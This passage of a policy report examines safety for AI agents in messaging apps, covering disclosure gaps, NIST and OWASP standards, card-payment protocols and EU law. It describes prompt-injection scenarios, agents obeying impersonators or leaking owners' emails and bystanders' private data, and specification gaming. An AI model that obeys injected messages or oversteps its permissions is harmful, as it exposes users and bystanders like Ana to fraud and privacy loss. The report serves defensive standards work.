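One product can operate at several levels. The *2025 AI Agent Index* puts Perplexity's ordinary search at level 2 and its Deep Research mode, which carries out a long investigation by itself, at level 5. ChatGPT can go from answering a question (level 1) to acting on websites (level 4) in the same chat window. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

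Ben might ask, "Can you get us a table for Thursday at eight?" wanting only to know whether one is free. An agent with access to a booking site could reasonably take this as a request to book. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, but a free reservation might not count as one. The problem may be worse in a messaging app, where the developer does not control the screen design. An agent's own app could change colour when the agent starts to act, but in WhatsApp its answers and its reports of completed actions look much the same.

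### The indexed agents that people can message

None of the 45 fields records whether people can use an agent through a messaging app. At least three of the thirty have been available that way: ChatGPT and Perplexity on WhatsApp, and Manus, a general-purpose agent, on Telegram. Microsoft's Copilot was also on WhatsApp, but the study covered Copilot Studio, a separate product that businesses use to build agents.

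ChatGPT has by far the most safety information of the three. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry, OpenAI tested for prompt injection, deception and many other risks, and outside groups examined dangers in areas including biology and cybersecurity. However, these tests come from the system card for the GPT-5 model. The researchers found no information on sandboxing, and the entry does not mention WhatsApp. They rated this version of ChatGPT at only level 1 or 2 and treated ChatGPT Agent as a separate product. Either product's documents are of little use to WhatsApp users who don't know which product's abilities the chat includes.

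Staufer and colleagues list no system card or outside test for Perplexity. They report that security researchers found prompt injection flaws in Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025. Those attacks came through web pages and links, so the findings do not show whether a WhatsApp message could have had the same effect on Perplexity's WhatsApp assistant.

Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi had the least safety information, each with an entry in only one of the eight fields. Manus is also one of the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns, so its one entry was apparently about those.

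Manus came to Telegram in February 2026, after the researchers had stopped collecting data. The Decoder's *Manus new "Agents" mode arrives on Telegram first despite Meta owning WhatsApp* reports that it offered every user the web version's full abilities, including research and multi-step tasks. Manus, which by then described itself as part of Meta, told users that the agent could see only what they sent it in its own chat. This addresses whether the agent can read bystanders' messages, but it is a promise rather than a test result, and it does not cover malicious text in a file or web page that the user asks the agent to read. Manus was suspended after the launch, and TestingCatalog's *Manus AI launched 24/7 Agent via Telegram and got suspended* reported that neither Telegram nor Meta had publicly explained why.

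### What the figures leave out

A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, but the researchers caution that the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly. The researchers also searched only in English and Mandarin and could have missed documents in other languages. Their figures therefore measure disclosure, and an agent with many blank fields could be safer than one with few. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those entries records a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI.

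An unpublished test is of little use to a platform deciding whether to admit an agent unless the developer shares it privately. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that developers may need formal requirements.

In February 2026, the University of Cambridge reported 198 blank fields and five agents with known incidents. The May revision raised these figures to 227 and eight. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the data still describe the market on 31 December 2025, before OpenClaw became widely known and Meta launched Muse. Meta's account of Muse would fill several safety fields, including guardrails, sandboxing and bug bounties, but contains no test results.

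OpenAI has since added a reward programme for flaws specific to AI, including prompt injections that make ChatGPT Agent leak a user's information. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires such an attack to work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which a stranger could keep trying on a messaging agent until it succeeded.

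## Work on agent standards at NIST and other standards bodies

OpenAI's 50 percent rule only determines which bug reports the company will pay for. Standards bodies would normally set a public limit on how often an agent may fail, but none has done so for messaging agents. The most prominent attempt to develop shared rules for agents is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched on 17 February 2026. NIST, a government agency, publishes technical guidance but cannot ban products. Since the launch, it has issued drafts, blog posts and voluntary advice on agents, mostly for organisations that use them at work.

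### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation, which funds research. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* notes that agents already manage email and calendars and shop for goods, which is much of what people ask Muse to do. NIST worries that people will be slow to adopt agents they cannot rely on or connect to other services.

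NIST divides its work on agent standards into three parts. First, it holds technical meetings and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards, while promoting US leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it encourages open protocols for agents, with National Science Foundation money for open-source projects. Third, it researches agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists "consumer comparison" as one purpose of the security evaluations it develops. If NIST ran the same attacks on Muse, ChatGPT and a typical OpenClaw installation and published the results, people could choose the safest even without an agreed pass threshold.

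CAISI had started collecting evidence before the launch. On 8 January it published a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. It asked how people attack agents, how developers should test them before release, and how to monitor them afterwards. The notice also covers agents that go wrong without an attacker, for example through specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. The defences it mentions include least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

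The public had 60 days to reply. According to CIO Dive, NIST said the answers would help it produce guidelines and best practices "to measure and improve the security of AI systems". A pass threshold requires measurement, because nobody can set a maximum failure rate without an agreed way to count failures.

CAISI also announced online listening sessions for April on barriers to AI use in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the sectors as financial services, health care and education, but not consumer messaging. It says that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what organisations demand of suppliers and what supervisors expect of regulated firms. A bank can refuse to buy an agent that does not follow NIST's advice, but someone who downloads Muse for free negotiates no contract, so guidance that spreads through procurement may take a long time to reach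 them.

### Telling an agent from its user

NIST has published the most detail on identity, meaning how a website can tell which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent acts for, and what it may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on this for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products. Much of this concept paper consists of questions to readers, such as how an agent can prove its authority to take a specific action and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

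In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that giving passwords to agents has quickly become common. When an agent logs in with a user's password, the site records the agent's actions as the user's. If Ben asked his agent to move a restaurant booking and it cancelled the wrong one, the site's records would show that Ben had cancelled it.

The alternative they recommend builds on OAuth, an established standard for granting limited access to an account. Ben logs in to the booking site himself and approves the agent's request. The site then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that represents this permission, and the agent never sees the password. The site can make the token expire after an hour, restrict it to bookings, and record that Ben's agent made the change.

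Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes the agent prove that it also holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows narrower permissions. For example, Ben could let the agent move one table booking from seven to eight without giving it control of all his bookings.

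WhatsApp's test feature for third-party agents appears to rely on an API key, a weaker kind of credential that works for anyone who obtains it. NIST warns that such keys do not prove who is using them and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

In the same post, Fisher and Galluzzo suggest using a sandbox to confine agents that run on a person's own computer. An agent that uses that person's account can impersonate them and access much of what they can. Muse's reading of Signal messages on a Mac showed how much an agent can see with its user's access.

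Fisher and Galluzzo also worry, as Meta's executives do, that too many requests lead people to approve by reflex. They compare this to a known attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "allow". One remedy is to show the user a plan for a whole errand and ask once, though they concede that there may be no standard for this yet.

For now, Booth and colleagues want to limit the project to agents inside organisations, where someone can see and control both the agents and the systems they use, though they say later rounds could cover individuals' agents. One of their examples is an office agent that manages calendars, which overlaps with what Ben wants. But an employer can register each agent and cancel its access when an employee leaves, while Ben has no IT department and the booking site has no record of his agent. NIST accepts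 that consumer cases are harder for this reason, and says that work by FIDO, an industry body for login standards, on tying agents to their users is still in its early phases.

Starting with employers is sensible if NIST wants results soon, and some of what it learns should apply to consumer services, which also use OAuth. Better identity checks would have helped in the Discord experiment, where Ash obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. They would have helped less in the case of the man whose home address Muse gave to a buyer, because nobody impersonated anyone and Muse may have had permission for every step. As a reader commented under NIST's post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

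The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The demonstration project was still at the planning stage at that point. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". If the project goes ahead, its main product will be a practice guide that shows organisations how to build such a system. A company could follow the guide closely and still not know how often its agent obeys malicious messages.

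### What NIST has published since April

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's newer drafts therefore refer to AI agents as "SI agents", though the technology is the same.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), published on 9 November, is the most relevant draft for testers. It classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, and NIST (2026) says in a bulletin that it focuses on attacks on agents. The draft is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary, but measuring an agent's resistance to each attack is a separate task. A common vocabulary is useful because two laboratories cannot compare their results on prompt injection if one counts only hidden text in web pages and the other also counts a polite request from a stranger.

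Another project could eventually produce requirements that an assessor can check. US federal agencies have to use NIST's catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the relevant measures and adding detail. In 2025, NIST proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. However, the latest outline listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* dates from January 2026 and deals with predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. An overlay for single agents might require an organisation to log every action its agent takes. It would still be written for organisations with security staff, unless someone adapted it for products that people install themselves.

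NIST has also worked with two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, on how to handle incidents in which an agent goes wrong. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The other two publications are *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which is a second blog post on identity, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), which is about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

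| Document | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First blog post on agent identity | 27 August | Blog post |
| Ten practices for incidents with agents | October | Voluntary guidance |
| Second blog post on agent identity | 27 October | Blog post |
| Summary of comments on the identity paper, with an online resource hub | By November | Open for comment |
| Classification of attacks and defences | 9 November | Initial public draft; comments due 18 December |
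| Evaluating uplift | 24 November | Draft for comment |
| Control overlays for agents | Proposed in 2025 | In preparation |

None of these documents is about consumer messaging, and none sets a pass threshold for an agent.

### OWASP's list of risks

Security specialists outside government have been quicker to agree on what can go wrong. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers have published a well-known "Top 10" of web security risks since 2003. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for agentic applications, meaning software built around AI agents. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, which builds on a longer catalogue of threats to agents that OWASP published in February 2025. The ranking reflects expert judgement about which dangers matter most rather than measurements of how often each one occurs.

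*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) covers risks including goal hijacking, tool misuse and identity abuse, all of which have close parallels in messaging. Goal hijacking includes prompt injection, such as a message that persuades Ben's agent to forward his bank statements. Tool misuse means doing harm with a tool that the agent has permission to use, and it can happen without an attacker. The non-refundable Airbnb booking that a Meta employee blamed on Muse would be an example. Identity abuse includes cases in which an agent lets somebody else use its owner's powers, as Jarvis did on Discord when it gave a stranger its owner's emails.

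Developers can use OWASP's list to check that a design has not overlooked a known risk. Dey and Viradecha report that in April 2026 Microsoft released a free toolkit that matches the listed risks to defences, such as sandboxes and filters on an agent's connections to its tools.

A list of risks is not a test that an agent can pass or fail. Two companies could both truthfully say that they have addressed goal hijacking, one of the listed risks, after very different work. One might have tried twenty malicious messages, blocked twelve and added a warning to its terms of service. The other might have tried ten thousand, in several languages and with the agent connected to a real inbox, and blocked all but three. A customer who read only their statements could not tell the companies apart. To turn the entry into a test, somebody would have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts, the agent's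 tools and permissions during the test, what counts as a failure, and how many failures are acceptable.

OWASP has done something like this for ordinary web software. Its Application Security Verification Standard contains hundreds of requirements that a tester can check individually, at three levels of strictness. Volunteers have drafted a counterpart for AI with a chapter on agents. The AI standard is a more promising basis for a test than the Top 10, although many of its requirements concern whether a defence exists, which is easier to establish than how well it works.

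### Formal standards and private certificates

International and regional standards bodies have finished several documents that apply to agents, but each covers either AI in general or how agents connect.

| Body | Work | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, the main international bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published in December 2023 |
| ETSI, a European body for telecoms and digital technology | EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | Published by January 2026 |
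| CEN and CENELEC, European bodies for most other products | Standards supporting the EU's AI Act | Risk management, quality management and security, among others | In preparation; target of late 2026 for the main ones |
| IETF, which writes internet protocols | WIMSE, Transaction Tokens and other drafts | Carrying identity and permission between programs | Drafts, which advance when participants broadly agree |
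| IEEE, an engineers' association | P3394 | A common interface for language model agents | Project without a firm public date |
| China's national standards system | Seven standards for connecting agents | How agents identify and find one another, collaborate and call tools | Released in June 2026 |

None of this work is specifically about consumer messaging. A comment under NIST's August blog post mentions work at ISO on "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. A standard for harnesses would be closer to what messaging needs, but the comment gives no project name or date.

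*China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes the Chinese standards as a unified framework. They are technical protocols, as are MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies share tasks. Dey and Viradecha report that Agent2Agent reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and had the support of more than 150 organisations. Protocols have advanced faster than safety tests, and a company that adopts a protocol gains customers and partners for its agent. A successful protocol also lets a user's agent reach more services, which makes the lack of a safety test more important.

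Some of the IETF's work would limit what an agent can do with those connections. According to NIST, Transaction Tokens are meant to help reduce an agent's authority as it passes work along. If Ben's agent asked a travel agency's software to find a hotel, that software would get permission to search for rooms but no access to Ben's email.

Of the published standards, ETSI's EN 304 223 covers the security of the AI system itself most fully. For example, it requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its functions need, and to assess the risk. An assessor could use this to challenge Muse's access to every notification on an Android phone. Meta could reply that Muse needs this access because its function is to help with whatever arrives on the phone. The permissions allowed therefore depend on how broadly a company defines its product, and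 companies usually define general-purpose agents very broadly.

Private certification has gone a little further towards testing agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced a scheme called AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack the agent and repeat their tests at least every three months. Repetition matters because a developer can replace an agent's model overnight. The link to insurance is also promising, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates how often agents fail.

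EFF's warning that a certificate may not cover the version sold to the public also applies here, because the scheme mainly serves companies that sell agents to other businesses.

### How connected devices got a standard

ETSI's AI standard began as a voluntary British code of practice, published in January 2025. The UK and ETSI had earlier taken the same route for internet-connected cameras, toys, speakers and other household devices, and that effort ended in a law. It is the nearest precedent for consumer agents.

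In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. Attackers used the devices to flood other computers with traffic. That October they hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people temporarily lost access to Twitter and Netflix. Most of them did not own a hijacked camera, so they were in much the same position as Ana, who bears some of the risk of an agent that Ben chose.

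The British government published a draft code for internet-connected consumer devices in March 2018 and the final version that October. The first three of its 13 guidelines were for manufacturers to stop using default passwords, give the public a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. In 2021 it added a companion document on how to test each requirement.

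Manufacturers were slow to act while the code was voluntary. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that about one in ten makers of connected consumer products had a public policy for reporting flaws in 2018, and only about a quarter had one in 2022. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the final code was published.

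The legal duty is much narrower than the standard. Each device must have a unique password or let its owner set one. The manufacturer must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates. It declares compliance itself and does not have to send the product to a laboratory. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

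Agreement was easier because the worst flaw, giving thousands of cameras the same password, was simple. Nobody could seriously defend it, and a tester can check for it in minutes. The test is pass or fail, so the drafters didn't have to agree on an acceptable failure rate. They also wrote most of the requirements as results and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, which made the text acceptable to companies with very different products.

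One government also helped by drafting 13 guidelines and taking them to ETSI, an international body, whose members could then amend them instead of arguing over where to begin. Other countries could adopt the resulting standard, EN 303 645. Singapore, for instance, drew on it for the security labels it introduced for consumer devices in 2020. A manufacturer that met the standard could use the same work in several markets.

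Some problems with messaging agents are as easy to check as a default password. A tester can tell an agent to stop, in several ordinary phrasings, while it is deleting emails and see whether it does. A tester can also change a stranger's display name to the owner's and see whether the agent obeys the stranger, or check that access to notifications is off until the user turns it on. A first code could cover such problems without waiting for agreement on prompt injection, where any requirement short of a complete block needs a tolerated failure rate.

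The comparison is weaker on timing. Cameras did roughly the same job in 2024 as in 2018, so a standard that took two years to write still described them. OpenClaw, by contrast, became one of GitHub's most popular projects within months of its first code. ETSI went from the British code to a European standard in about a year for AI, compared with 20 months for cameras. It did this by setting general requirements for all AI systems, so someone else still has to write the detailed requirements for messaging agents.

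## How the payments industry writes rules for agents

Card companies have begun to write detailed requirements for how agents spend people's money. Visa and Mastercard compete for the same banks and shops, yet members from both companies chair a group drafting common rules for purchases by agents. The drafts deal mainly with proving that a person authorised a purchase, and cover much less of what an agent reads and decides before checkout.

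### What the card companies want agents to prove

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the login-standards body, announced its work on agents on 28 April. A new group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working out how a person can delegate a task without handing over a password, and how a website can verify that an agent acts for that person. NIST is asking similar questions about agents inside organisations. FIDO's payments group, which Visa and Mastercard chair, started from two existing texts, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. FIDO also certifies products, so its specifications could eventually lead to tests. The FIDO Alliance concedes that, for now, companies are building this market "without agreed standards" for trust, authorisation and intent.

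Visa had already tackled a more basic problem, which is that online shops block many automated visitors because some are fraudsters, and their filters can also block a customer's agent. In October 2025, Visa released the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare (Visa, 2025). Each request from the agent carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the shop compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) specifies that each signature works only once, for one website and one action, such as browsing or paying. The shop learns that Visa has approved the agent, but not how often the agent obeys malicious messages.

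Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a chain of up to three signed records that links an agent's purchase to the customer's instruction. The company that provides the card details signs the first, which ties the card to a key on the customer's device for about a year. The customer uses that key to sign the second, which limits what the agent may buy and lasts between one and 30 days. The agent signs the third when it makes the purchase, and it expires after about five minutes. The shop can then trace the order back to the customer's limits, and the card network can do the same for the payment.

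A monthly budget is harder to enforce, because each purchase can be within the limit even when the total exceeds it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries and goes over that limit on its fourth purchase. EMVCo is a technical body owned by six rival card networks. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) proposed a shared record of such permissions, which banks and shops could check before, during and after a purchase.

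| Work | What it would show | Who checks | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approved this agent, which wants to browse or pay here | Shop | Public since October 2025; first version covers Visa's network |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The purchase is within limits the customer signed | Shop and card network | Draft 0.1, published in March 2026 |
| Google's AP2 | The same, with each payment tied to one order | Shop, card provider and payment processor | Version 0.2; now with FIDO |
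| EMVCo's Intent Services | The permission is still active, and later purchases fit it | Banks, shops and others with access | Draft; comments closed on 30 September 2026 |
| FIDO's agent login work | The agent acts for a user who has logged in | Any online service | Group formed in April 2026 |

Few people buy things through AI agents yet. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October but did not disclose how many purchases their agents made. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4 percent by number and 0.2 percent by value. In March, Fourez wrote in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for agents, in the coming months. At the end of October,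 shops and payment processors were still preparing for agent purchases that use stand-ins for card numbers, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

### Buying a ticket under a price limit

Suppose Ben messages his agent, "Get me a ticket for Saturday's concert, no more than $80." He will be at work when tickets go on sale, so he wants the agent to buy one without asking again. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how this could work.

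The agent first turns Ben's sentence into two draft permissions, which AP2 calls mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers what it may pay. The limits available in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* include lists of allowed merchants and acceptable items. Here the agent enters one concert ticket, two ticket sellers and an $80 limit.

Ben then has to approve the drafts on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model. If he typed "yes" in the chat instead, the agent would read his answer and report it to the shop, and AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. A messaging agent would therefore have to send him to a separate screen to read the limits and sign them. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent that copied them could not use them. AP2 also recommends that the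 mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

When the sale opens, the agent finds a ticket for $72. The seller signs a description of the order and sends it to the agent. The agent fills in final versions of both mandates, signs them with its own key, and includes a hash of the order. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if the text changes.

The agent shows the payment mandate to the company that holds Ben's card details, such as his bank. That company's software checks the payment against Ben's limits and releases a credential for this purchase. If the price had been $95, this check should have failed. The seller receives the credential and the checkout mandate, then checks that the hash matches its own order and that the ticket is one Ben allowed. If these checks pass, the payment goes through, and the agent receives one signed receipt for the order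 and another for the payment.

That evening Ben discovers that the ticket is for Sunday and asks his bank to reverse the charge. The bank can collect the two mandates and the two receipts, recompute the hashes and check what Ben signed, what the agent chose and what the seller sold. If the limits Ben signed specified Saturday, the seller should have rejected the order. If the agent left the date out of the mandate and Ben didn't notice, the records show that he authorised any ticket to the concert for up to $80.

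Ben typed "Saturday" in the chat, which is not one of the four documents. AP2 leaves others to decide how an agent works out what its user wants and how banks and merchants resolve disputes. The protocol can therefore show that Ben signed a permission, but it doesn't settle whether he should get his money back.

### What valid signatures leave open

An attacker could mislead the agent before Ben signs anything. A stranger might message Ben that the concert hall has moved its ticket sales to a new website, and the agent might add that site to the list of allowed sellers. Ben, who doesn't know who sells the tickets, approves the list. Every later check succeeds because the fraudulent seller is on the list. AP2 limits the damage, since the attacker cannot raise the $80 ceiling once Ben has signed. But the agent still chooses within those limits, and malicious text can influence that choice.

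Some of Ben's wishes may also be hard for software to enforce. In Mastercard's draft, the software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant, while details such as a product's brand, colour or size are only context. A stricter mandate would catch more mistakes, but Ben would have more to read before signing.

AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the roles in a purchase. A company could make Ben's agent, run the screen where he approves its limits and store his card. The signatures would still make the records harder to alter afterwards, but the same company would control both the agent and the main check on it.

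An agent can also choose badly. Visa (2026) published a benchmark in November in which 22 AI models each tried 15 shopping tasks three times. The customer in each task left some requirements unsaid, and the model had to ask about them, then buy a suitable product or decline to buy. The models failed 42.8 percent of attempts, and 54 percent of those failures, or about 23 percent of all attempts, ended in a purchase. In some of these purchases, the model may have picked a suitable product without asking enough questions. The best models passed 82.2 percent of their attempts. AP2 would have stopped only the purchases that broke a limit the customer had signed.

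Outsiders can examine the tasks behind these figures, but Visa presents the benchmark as research to help the industry, not as a test that an agent must pass before using a Visa card. The benchmark also leaves out attacks on the agent and does not yet cover checkout and payment.

These protocols mostly protect privacy within the purchase itself. AP2 requires the agent to show each company only the parts of Ben's mandate that company needs, so the ticket seller need not learn about his other limits. But the agent may have searched his chats with Ana to find out when she was free, and sent her messages to its maker's servers. No mandate or receipt has to record this. Ana would have no claim under the protocol, because she is not a party to the purchase.

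### Joint drafts and rival products

The card companies still compete with each other. Visa expects to double its number of AI partners within months, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard has made two large deals. OpenAI works with both networks. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

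At the same time, the companies keep starting joint projects. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) describes an alliance of about two dozen firms that began work in August on common ways to authorise agents' purchases and manage the risks. In September, Visa and Mastercard joined the Singapore-based payment company Ant International in a project to identify agents. Each company will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). This division seems sensible because a shop benefits if every network identifies an agent in the same way, and each network can still decide which agents to trust.

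The number of joint projects is a problem, and EMVCo warns that the mix of existing and emerging protocols could fragment the market. However, Mastercard supports a method of recognising agents that builds on the same internet standard for signatures as Visa's protocol, so a shop that supports one may be able to reuse part of that work for the other.

### How card security became one standard

Card companies have merged competing rules before. In the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB each had their own security programme for businesses that handled card numbers. Visa's US programme took effect in 2001. A shop that accepted all five cards had to satisfy five sets of rules for the same computers. In December 2004 the companies aligned their programmes in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, and in September 2006 they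 founded a council to maintain it.

PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, which the council breaks down into details that an assessor can check. For example, a shop may not keep the security code printed on a card after the bank approves the payment. The largest merchants generally need a formal assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

The council writes the standard, and the networks enforce it through contracts. Each network has contracts with the banks that collect payments for shops, and those banks have contracts with the shops. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can fine the shop's bank, which usually passes the cost on to the shop. In the worst case, the shop can no longer take cards.

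The networks have used that power. In 2005, intruders broke into CardSystems Solutions, a US company that processed card payments, and exposed as many as 40 million accounts. CardSystems had stored data that the rules prohibited it from keeping. Visa and American Express announced that they would bar it from processing their cards, and another company soon bought the business. An auditor had passed CardSystems the year before under Visa's earlier programme, so an outside assessment did not guarantee that the company was following the rules.

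### Which of these conditions messaging has

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues for using payments as a model for AI safety standards. For messaging agents, the comparison is strongest on enforcement. WhatsApp or Telegram can disconnect an agent much as a card network can cut off a processor. But a messaging app cannot disconnect an agent that reads messages through a phone's notifications, as Muse did with Signal. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, also sells its own agents, so it would be judging its competitors, whereas Visa does not compete with the shops it disciplines.

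The card companies also had five programmes to merge, and businesses were tired of complying with all of them. A developer who offers an agent on WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord would have the same reason to prefer one safety test to three. But none of those platforms requires such a test yet, so developers have no duplicated work to reduce.

Losses from card fraud are also easier to count than harm to privacy. A bank can add up the false charges on stolen cards and often trace them to a shop where all the victims had paid. After intruders stole card data from the processor Heartland in 2008, the company agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. The loss from an unwanted Airbnb booking can be counted too, and payment rules may well reduce such losses. But it is hard to put a figure on the harm when an agent reads a sister's private messages, and she may never find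 out that it happened.

Messaging differs most from payments on liability. The card networks' rules determine which bank or shop bears the cost of a fraudulent charge, and the networks can change those rules to make companies adopt safer technology. In October 2015, they moved the cost of many counterfeit-card frauds in the United States onto whichever bank or shop had not adopted chip cards, which gave many shops a financial reason to buy new terminals. No comparable rule makes an agent's developer or a messaging platform pay when an agent leaks a conversation. Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, and a bystander like Ana has no contract with anyone that covers Ben's agent.

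## Laws that apply to an agent in a chat

Privacy and product laws can protect people who never agreed to use a product, so Ana may have rights if Ben's agent mishandles her message. Several of these laws already bind the makers of messaging agents. In the EU and the United States, they require honesty, care with personal data and basic security, but they do not specify how often an agent may fail.

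Suppose Ana sends Ben a WhatsApp message before a dinner. She asks for a gluten-free cake, says she has given up alcohol because of new antidepressants, and asks him to keep that to himself. Ben's agent can read his notifications, and he tells it to order a cake that Ana can eat. The agent forwards her whole message to a local shop, though it could have just asked for a gluten-free cake, and the shop's staff read about her medication. Nobody has attacked the agent, and Ben doesn't see what it sends.

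### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, so Ben's agent should tell the cake shop's staff that it is an AI ordering for Ben. It does not have to notify Ana if it only reads her message, but it would have to if it answered her.

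Under the non-binding guidelines, a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is a machine-readable mark that people cannot see. Telegram's data field identifying a bot as the sender would therefore not satisfy the duty unless the app also showed Ana a notice. If Ben asked only for a draft, checked it and sent it himself, Ana would not need a notice.

The duty falls on the agent's maker. Ben has no duties under the Act because he uses the agent for purely personal purposes, and a platform that only carries an agent's messages is not responsible for labelling them. Free, open-source systems have to comply, but free components do not, and OpenClaw's developers might argue that their software is only a component because each owner supplies the language model. If they are right, an OpenClaw agent could write to Ana and no one would be legally required to make it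 identify itself.

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An agent could still disclose that it is an AI and then pass on Ana's medical details. The Act's requirements on accuracy, security and human oversight would be more useful here, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, but not ordering a cake or managing someone's messages.

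In July 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The table lists the Act's current dates, taken from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the dates of two other laws that affect agents.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI systems must tell people that they are AI |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers of digital products must report exploited security flaws and severe incidents |
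| 2 December 2026 | AI systems already on sale before August must put machine-readable marks on what they generate |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules cover software |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining security requirements for digital products |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

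### Ana's personal data

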